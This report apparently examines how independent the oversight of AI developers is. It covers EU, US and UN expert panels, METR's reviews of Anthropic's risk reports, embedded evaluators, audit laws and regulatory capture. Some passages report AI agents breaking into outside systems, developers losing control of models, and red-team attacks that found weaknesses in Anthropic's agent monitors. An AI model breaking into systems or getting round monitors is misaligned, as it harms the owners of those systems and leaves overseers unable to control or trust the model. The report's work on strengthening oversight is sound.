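The panel mostly advises when the AI Office asks, but it can also raise a concern that the office would prefer to leave alone, by issuing a qualified alert. The procedure, which the Commission's regulation and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) set out, runs as follows:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They need no request from the AI Office, but they must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or that it meets the Act's test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it.
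2. They write down the relevant facts, the reasons for their suspicion and the provider's contact details.
3. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members must agree, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete, and the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it.
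6. The office either closes the alert or uses its powers. It can demand documents, have the model evaluated, or ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Before acting it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit.
7. If the office acts, three panel members help to advise the Commission on what to do.

The AI Office therefore has to decide what to do about an alert, but the regulation does not require it to agree with the panel or to explain why it has closed the alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information, which are much less serious. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and matters affecting the EU's strategic interests, but this requirement does not mention alerts by name. A narrow reading would let the office close an alert without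 the public ever learning of it.

Getting the evidence for an alert may be harder than winning the vote. The panel cannot demand anything from a developer. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request documents, but the office can refuse if it thinks the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel thus needs help gathering evidence from the same office that then judges whether the evidence is good enough. If the office grants the request, only the three members working on the task may see the documents, so the other 57 would have to rely largely on those three members' account when they vote.

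Many panel members would also be novices on the subject they were voting on. Suppose a model gives useful help with making a virus. The panel has a few members who know biosecurity, along with lawyers, economists and robotics specialists. The biosecurity experts would have to persuade at least 25 or so colleagues who could not check the biology themselves. Requiring a majority vote protects companies from one alarmed member, but the vote may be slow or fail when only a handful of people understand the danger. Members also seem to do this work unpaid, since the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

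On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The Commission has published the meeting's topics but no conclusions, and by early November it had not announced an alert. The meeting still shows that the panel could gather within weeks of that summer's incidents, which expert panels that publish once a year cannot easily do.

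### Company leaders on the President's council

President Trump named the first 13 members of his science council on 25 March 2026 and can add up to 11 more. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that almost all were current or former chief executives of technology companies. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025. Under President Biden, 19 of the 28 members were academics, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*.

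In October 2026 the council took on a report about the risks of AI. Zuckerberg and Brin will therefore help assess the dangers of models that their own companies build, and Huang will help assess the dangers of models that run on Nvidia's chips. They will probably not write much of the report, because staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, have usually drafted the council's reports. But whoever chooses a report's questions and approves its conclusions still has a great deal of influence over it.

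The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to prevent lopsided advice. It requires a federal advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. The committee's advice must not be "inappropriately influenced" by whoever appointed it or by any special interest. The council must also announce its meetings in advance, as it did through the Federal Register (2021) under President Biden, and open most of them to the public. The order that set up Trump's council also says that members "shall have diverse perspectives and expertise", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

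The balance rule is difficult to enforce. Congress did not define "fairly balanced", and some federal judges have held that the standard is too vague for courts to apply, though others disagree. In 2020 a judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the law, partly because every member came from law enforcement. The commission had nearly finished by then, and the judge let the government publish the commission's report with a notice about the violation. A council of technology executives reporting on AI risk seems similar, but the government could reply that the council covers all of science and technology, and that the president still has seats to fill.

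Rules on members' finances also have gaps. Outside experts on federal committees often serve as "special government employees", who must file reports on their financial interests that the government normally keeps confidential. This confidentiality hardly matters for someone whose fortune consists of Meta shares, because the conflict is already well known. The law forbids such employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, but officials can waive the ban for a committee member if they decide that the need for that person's services outweighs the conflict.

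There are good reasons to have such people on the council. They know what their companies plan to build and how much computing power they are buying, often long before any academic does. Some are also distinguished engineers. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026), and Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, praised both Martinis and Su as outstanding. A president may also find it easier to get companies to adopt a safety measure if their leaders helped design it. Companies will lobby the White House in any case, and on a council they must do some of it in public.

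These are good reasons to have a few company leaders on the council, but weaker reasons to have twelve out of thirteen. Nvidia and AMD are rivals, and so are Meta and Google, so their leaders might correct one another's claims about chips or models. They are much less likely to correct a claim that suits all of them, such as the claim that strict rules would do more harm than good. By Goldman's test, their agreement on that point is weak evidence, because they would probably agree whether it was true or not. It would be strong evidence if they told the president that their own models needed tighter control.

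A panel can take advice from companies without giving them votes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and a separate council through which companies could advise it. Up to three people with industry ties could also join each working group, where their knowledge would be most useful. Similarly, companies in the EU have seats on an Advisory Forum. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the forum as a source of advice on standards and on problems in applying the Act, but the forum cannot issue a qualified alert.

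The 1972 law does require the president to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential committee such as the council, either what the government proposes to do about the recommendations or why it will do nothing. AI can change a lot in a year, and a president who picked the council's members is unlikely to get a report that is awkward to answer.

### The UN panel and its undeclared interests

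The UN panel had the most competitive selection of the three. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 in February 2026. No country may have more than two members. In March the members elected their co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

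Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members of the UN panel whose main job is at a big American technology company. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director of Sberbank, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers, but they still work for them.

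Governments agreed that the panel should be independent of big companies, but disagreed about how independent it should be from governments. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, which richer countries fiercely opposed. As a result, the founding resolution was vague and left the panel to write its own rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The panel had about four months to write these rules and produce its first report.

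That report came out in July 2026, and within days Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The UN requires members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the report contained no declarations that readers could check. It named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on a technology fortune) but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of capture, but they objected that the panel was asking the public to take its independence on trust.

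They also found signs that the panel's membership might have shaped the report's content. The report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel may have judged these topics most important, but it did not explain how it chose its priorities. The report warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own models, but it relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. It noted that "no member endorses every point", but did not show where members disagreed. That may be the most serious omission for a non-expert minister, because the disputed questions are the ones on which a second opinion would be most useful.

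In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raised a more basic objection, that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this definition will overlook those people's responsibility. Few ministers would think to ask who chose the definition, because it looks like a technical matter.

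Byline Times (2026) reported in September that the panel had ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after its investigation. A conflict of interest does not mean that a member gave biased advice. But the UN would have been in a stronger position if it had published the ties itself in February, because readers could have judged how much each one mattered and the newspaper would have had little new to report.

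Tucker and colleagues compare how three other international bodies handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, keeps its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database and uses them to decide which discussions and votes an expert may join. The World Health Organization discloses its advisors' interests for particular meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review climate research for governments, keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee review them.

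Confidentiality can help because experts may be more candid on a form their rivals will never read, and because some good candidates would refuse to publish their investments. But it can also make advice harder to defend. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the World Health Organization kept secret the names of the committee advising it on the emergency, to protect the members from pressure. When it released the names the following year, it disclosed that several members had declared ties to drug companies. The secrecy had made the committee's advice harder to defend, even if those ties had made no difference.

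The IPCC had no formal policy on conflicts of interest until 2011, 23 years after its creation. The UN's AI panel is therefore not unusually slow to adopt one, but it has less time. A climate assessment takes six or seven years and goes through several rounds of review, which can catch a biased passage even if nobody knows the author's interests. An annual report on AI gets much less checking, so its readers have more reason to ask who wrote it.

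Governments also approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which lets them weaken a finding but makes it hard for them to disown it afterwards. The AI panel's findings do not need the UN's review or approval, so the panel can speak more freely, but governments can also ignore it more easily.

### One expert in several seats

Yoshua Bengio is the only person on both the EU and UN panels. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government commissioned. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that as chair he had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. His last documented term ended in March 2026. He also advises the Canadian government, and since July 2025 he has been on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research on keeping AI under control.

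Governments have clear reasons to keep choosing him. He is among the most cited scientists alive and knows the technology thoroughly, but does not work for an AI company, and few people fit that description. He can also use what he learns on one panel in the next, which saves governments time.

Financial ties are a more familiar threat to independence. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to employ researchers and writers for the safety report. Officials assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires, but have not published the assessment. The Alignment Project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio also founded, for research he leads. The government told the House of Lords that the programme's advisory board plays no part in choosing who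 gets grants, but did not answer a question about what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stood aside. The board helps guide the programme's direction, so a member could influence what kind of research the programme funds without voting on a grant.

Kahl objects that each institution checks only its own decision. A procurement officer looks at a contract, a grant panel at applications, and an appointments committee at a candidate's suitability. All of them can do their jobs properly without anyone considering how the roles affect each other. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of anything, and the government had announced both the project and his link to LawZero. No single body could supervise appointments by Britain, Canada, the EU and the UN, but each of the four could ask about a candidate's other roles and publish what it decided to do about them.

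A minister who finds the same warning in the *International AI Safety Report*, a UN report and an EU opinion should count them as more than one opinion but fewer than three. They are only partly independent, because one person led two of the panels and votes on the third, and all three draw on much of the same research. Still, dozens of other experts worked on each and could have objected. The minister would learn more from finding out which members of each panel had examined the evidence for that warning than from counting the reports.

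One appointment can also help an expert get another. When Britain made Bengio chair of the safety report, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his qualifications. Later bodies could then cite the chairmanship. Kahl points out that outsiders can't tell whether several appointments reflect independent judgements of an expert's merit or one judgement that others have copied. In Huang's simulation, the scientists whom others consulted most were often not the most accurate, for much the same reason. Bengio's scientific record is too long to be explained by luck, but it is in computer science, and these panels also advise on law, economics and biology.

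A government could reduce the risk by limiting how many related panels one person may lead. It would lose some expertise, but perhaps not much, since the UN had 2,600 applicants for 40 places.

### A committee whose letters get an answer

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing committee, has advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, since the commission opened in 1975. It has up to 15 part-time members, mostly engineers and scientists, who serve four-year terms. By law, it reviews applications to build and run nuclear power plants. It questions the company and the commission's staff, usually in public, and sends its conclusions to the commission in a public letter. The staff reply in writing and must explain why if they reject a recommendation.

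Much of this is the result of a letter the committee wrote in 1956, when it was advising the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the letter, the committee warned that nobody yet knew enough to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The Commission kept the letter from the public and allowed construction to begin. Congress found out, and in 1957 it passed a law that made the committee permanent, required it to review reactor applications and made its reports on them public. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

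The regulator can overrule the committee, just as the US drug regulator has approved a drug that its own panel voted against, but it has to do so publicly. A legislator who knows no nuclear physics can compare the committee's letter with the staff's reply and see whether the staff answered the point or avoided it. Goldman suggested that novices look for this, and the regulator's procedure gives them an exchange to check.

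None of the three AI panels has an equivalent. The EU's qualified alert comes closest, and it would come closer if the Commission published each alert, with business secrets removed, along with the AI Office's reasons for acting on it or closing it. The nuclear committee also routinely sees the applicant's full safety case, while the EU panel must request documents separately for each task.

A law can protect such a committee only in the ways it spells out. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus it on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee kept its reviews of reactor applications because Congress had written them into the statute in 1957, but the work it had since taken on by custom had no such protection.

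## Can overseers rely on outside evaluators of AI models?

An outside evaluator runs its own tests or reads company documents that the public never sees, so it can tell an overseer things that an expert panel usually cannot. According to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, one of its staff members spent three weeks in 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. Professors working from published papers could not have looked for them.

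An evaluator can help uncover problems before it has tested anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering records that METR had requested, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic might not have found this case without METR's request. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

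### Access, time and the right to publish

The developer usually decides what an evaluator may see and for how long. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer either invites or hires an evaluator, and controls the terms in both cases. It cites reports of developers who withheld details of a model or set extremely short deadlines. An evaluator that found nothing dangerous in three days may have run out of time. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the contracts between developers and evaluators. An overseer who reads "no dangerous behaviour found" may therefore not know whether the work took three days or three months.

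Publication rights vary even between two reviews of the same company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October 2026, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

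If a company can veto the release of an outside evaluation, overseers see only the evaluations it allows. The veto matters even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften a finding without being asked. An arrangement that at least lets overseers know when something is missing is better for non-experts.

Evaluators also have to keep secrets, or no company would give them access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This means fewer of their colleagues can check the work.

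### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 show how much an overseer can learn from an evaluator with no legal powers. In March, METR examined the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its makers. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy, including five passages missing from the public version. METR (2026) combined the report with its own evidence, such as its estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model can usually complete, measured in the hours they take a human.

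METR reviewed both the original report and a revised version that Anthropic sent three weeks later. It did much the same in May with the report on automated research, and its updated review still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR published the original and updated reviews together, with an appendix listing the differences. A director with no technical training can read that appendix and ask why METR dropped or kept a particular criticism.

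Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because the report is about whether Claude can be trusted.

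In its October review of the misalignment section, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

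A director could infer that METR thought the models of mid-July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not that the safeguards worked. METR's conclusion depended on the models' limited capabilities, so it would not necessarily apply to later models. Anthropic released a stronger model less than three weeks after the review came out.

Doubt about whether an assessment would detect a high risk also makes a finding of "low" less reassuring. Suppose an overseer starts with a 30% probability that the risk is high, and an assessment finds "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the assessment would detect a high risk 90% of the time, a finding of "low" reduces the overseer's probability to about 4%. If it would detect a high risk only 40% of the time, the probability falls to about 21%. These detection rates are made up, but an overseer should ask an evaluator for its own estimate, and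 an inability to give even a rough one is also useful information.

METR's November work went deeper because Anthropic gave it the private version of the August report and a good deal of other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private version with the public one, which differed on an important point. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

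The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was. Only someone who saw both versions could have discovered this. A legislator could not have found it by reading the public report more carefully or by hiring a cleverer advisor to read it.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's own reasoning in the November assessment, however, because it is redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be especially useful in such cases, but a legislator cannot get one from an expert who has not seen the evidence. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, can ask for the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose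 that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive unredacted audit reports.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need some information that documents leave out. Staff who feel free to talk can tell them which test went wrong, or which incident the managers argued about.

In July 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

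Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

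OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company did not give more specific reasons.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to a well-meaning nonprofit, and it may have good reasons not to say publicly what they gave away. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule when nobody had made clear how far it applied to work with an evaluator.

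The effect on other staff may not depend on who was right. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Engineers who do not know which remarks to an evaluator could end their careers will probably say less, and the evaluator may not notice, because holding back can look much like having nothing to report. A later review based on staff interviews could therefore find fewer problems even if the company had become no safer.

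An overseer could ask the company for a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, and for interviews without managers present. Someone outside management, such as a board committee, could decide whether a disclosure broke the rule before anyone is fired for it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be an obvious choice.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI made a similar promise that month. Kalkar and colleagues attribute both promises to public and political pressure after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or leaked data.

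Anthropic began in October with six METR employees, who got company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms are better than in METR's earlier reviews. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

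Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it is checking. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, the shared research centre, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to stand aside.

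The point about authority seems structurally right to me, and it applies to any evaluator whose access depends on a promise.

The complaint about personal ties is weaker, because METR published unwelcome conclusions in May, October and November despite its closeness to Anthropic. Those ties could still affect which questions METR's staff think to ask.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, which is building a full evaluation practice through the partnership, is harder to judge by that standard than METR. It has revenue of about $70 billion a year and does not need Anthropic's fees. But it also earns money helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two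 companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt that business. Under the rules for pay consultants, a board committee would have to consider such a tie before hiring the firm.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. Anthropic's October terms partly address this concern, though the November assessment was published under the broader right to redact. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that policymakers will come to see evaluation on a developer's premises, and on its terms, as normal. Hospitals and employers need to know how the models they use perform in a ward or a hiring office, which a team at the developer's headquarters may never examine.

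Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. A small team of evaluators can learn a great deal about a model, but an overseer still needs some way to tell whether they tested for the right things.

### How much assurance an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, which are meant to show an overseer how much an auditor had to trust the company's statements. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The third and fourth levels require auditors to assume still less. Brundage and colleagues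 recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading companies.

METR's October review relied on one company document, so it could not have provided more than the first level. The embedded team could move towards the second if it is allowed to follow a problem from one department to another. A minister learns more from the level than from the word "audited", which covers both.

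Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind every audit, and want the audit to lapse automatically if any assumption stops being true. Companies could correct factual errors, but could not choose the auditor's methods or look for an auditor who would give a favourable verdict. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in the company they audit. Shares are a common problem because AI companies pay staff partly in stock, and former staff are often the people best able to examine a model. Disclosure lets an overseer discount the advice, but a non-expert has to guess by how much. Anthropic's condition that evaluators hold no shares is easier to apply. It excludes some good evaluators, though fewer now that the company's shares trade publicly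 and former employees can sell them more easily.

The proposal has its own conflict of interest, because several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would do the auditing and would benefit from more demand for it. This is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, but it gives little reason to doubt their account of what today's audits cannot establish, since that account is unflattering to their own work.

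### What the laws require

Several American states and members of Congress want to give outside evaluation a legal basis through independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main measures.

| Measure | Who must undergo a check | Who may do the checking | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
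| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | IVOs that a state agency has designated | Designation by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, for catastrophic risk | Independent, qualified professionals | Every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | A pilot programme, using risk standards set by the state | Up to five IVOs that the state selects | Enacted, as a pilot |
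| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, federal discussion draft of June 2026 | Frontier models, for catastrophic risk | IVOs licensed mainly by the US centre | Not law |
| FRONTIER AI Act, federal bill of July 2026 | Large frontier developers, for catastrophic risk | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Every six months, if it passes |

California's law provides for approved checkers but doesn't require anyone to use them, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid being checked. The law could still help if insurers or large customers start requiring checks. A companion law will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois does require the largest developers to submit to an audit, but the first audits are more than a year away. Virginia has only asked a commission to study the idea, and a bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

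Annual audits are also slow for this industry. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluator examined, so each new version would need its own evaluation. Anthropic replaced its leading models after about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. Even the six-monthly checks in the federal bill could miss a model released and replaced between them, unless auditors also examine how the company makes its decisions, which changes less often.

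Licensing limits who may do the work, but a developer that can choose any licensed checker may still choose the most lenient, and every checker knows this. Connecticut's pilot gives the state control over a very short list of licensed checkers. The federal proposals would give the Commerce Department or its testing centre control of licensing, so checkers might have to worry about offending officials as well as developers.

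### Who should pay?

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million for each assessment and needs two a year. The contract is worth $20 million over the next five years. If an unwelcome finding makes the evaluator 30 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, reporting it costs the evaluator an expected $6 million, three times the fee for the assessment. This can affect a report even if nobody offers a bribe, because the evaluator can describe a borderline result in the more favorable of two reasonable ways.

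A common fund would remove most of that cost. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee, and an independent body would choose the evaluator and pay it from the fund. The developer would pay the same amount whatever the finding, and could not reward a lenient evaluator with the next job. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting the money, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them as separate tasks, and look for a way to do all three without burdening taxpayers. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, a package of changes that included a similar way of choosing and paying pollution auditors made their reports more accurate.

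The fund would also need safeguards. Developers would lobby over who runs it, and evaluators might still go easy on a company in the hope of getting consulting work or a job there. Fees would be hard to set, because a flat fee would favour the biggest developers, while a small company with a dangerous model might pay too little under a fee based on revenue.

Donors already pay for some evaluations. METR raised about $71 million in commitments within six months in 2026, around seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. An evaluator with that much money can do without a company's goodwill, but it still needs the company to cooperate. AI companies have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and METR relies on this for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors may also have strong views about AI, and they can stop giving.

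Those who bear the risk could pay evaluators instead. An insurer that covers a developer's losses will lose money if an evaluator is too lenient, so it has a reason to hire a strict one. Brundage and colleagues want governments to clarify what insurance covers and to require audits of any AI systems that governments buy. But the worst AI disasters could cost more than any insurer could cover, and an insurer has less reason to care about losses it won't have to pay. The arrangement may also not last. Credit-rating agencies used to charge investors, but from the 1970s they mostly charged the companies whose debt they rated, partly because photocopiers let investors read ratings without paying. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign the agencies, but the commission did not set one up after studying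 it.

A common fund looks like the best of these options for compulsory audits, with donors paying to investigate awkward questions that no rule requires anyone to ask. The fund would work only if the body in charge had several competent evaluators to choose from. If only one organisation can judge whether an AI company is losing control of its models, random assignment will always pick that organisation, and it will still need the company to give it access.

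## How does the overseen company come to shape advice, and which safeguards work?

Paying evaluators from a common fund would stop an AI company from rewarding a lenient evaluator with the next contract. The company could still hire away the evaluator's best staff, withhold important test results, or persuade most of the field to share its view of the risks. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others, so an overseer needs to know which is happening.

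### What capture is, and what does not prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit, as Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Stigler was thinking mainly of established firms that welcome strict rules because these keep competitors out. But companies can also gain from weak rules, or from strict ones that nobody enforces.

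Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a definition that covers all of these. Capture has occurred if industry influence brought about a policy that goes against the public interest. This excludes foolish laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies lobbied for.

Dickinson sees the risk of capture as one reason to leave AI mostly to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. That would give companies fewer new rules to influence, but judges and juries need technical advice too.

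The political scientist Daniel Carpenter warned in 2013 that a rule can match what an industry wants even if the industry has captured no one. He asks anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of that move.

Suppose a legislature drops a rule that identifies risky models by the computing power used to train them, after an AI company has lobbied against it. This looks suspicious, but the company may have been right, since Bengio and colleagues, who do not speak for the companies, also found that such rules may now miss dangerous models. Anyone who blames the lobbying would have to show that the legislature should have kept the rule or replaced it with a stronger one, and that it would have done so without the lobbying.

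### Four routes to influence

The most familiar way a company shapes advice is through money, including jobs that an advisor hopes to get later. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules.

A company can also control what an advisor knows. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the power companies for much of its knowledge. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was more reassuring than its private estimate.

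The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described almost the opposite method in 2010. A company with plenty of lawyers and scientists can submit so much technical material, perhaps all of it accurate, that regulators cannot absorb it and poorer groups give up trying to reply.

Finally, advisors may come to see things as the company does. James Kwak, writing about the regulators who oversaw banks before the 2008 financial crisis, called this cultural capture. People more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, higher in status, or in their social circle. An advisor influenced this way has nothing to declare and may sincerely feel independent.

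The table gives evidence that would point to each route, and a harmless explanation that an overseer should rule out first.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Money and future jobs | Advisors with a tie favour the company more than similar advisors without one | The company hires people who already agreed with it |
| Control of information | The advice changes once the advisor sees what the company held back | The company was protecting customers or security |
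| Volume of material | Advisors repeat claims they had no time to check, and critics stop responding | The subject needs long documents |
| Shared outlook and social ties | People in one circle agree, while competent outsiders with the same evidence do not | The circle knows something the outsiders don't |

### What policy insiders reported

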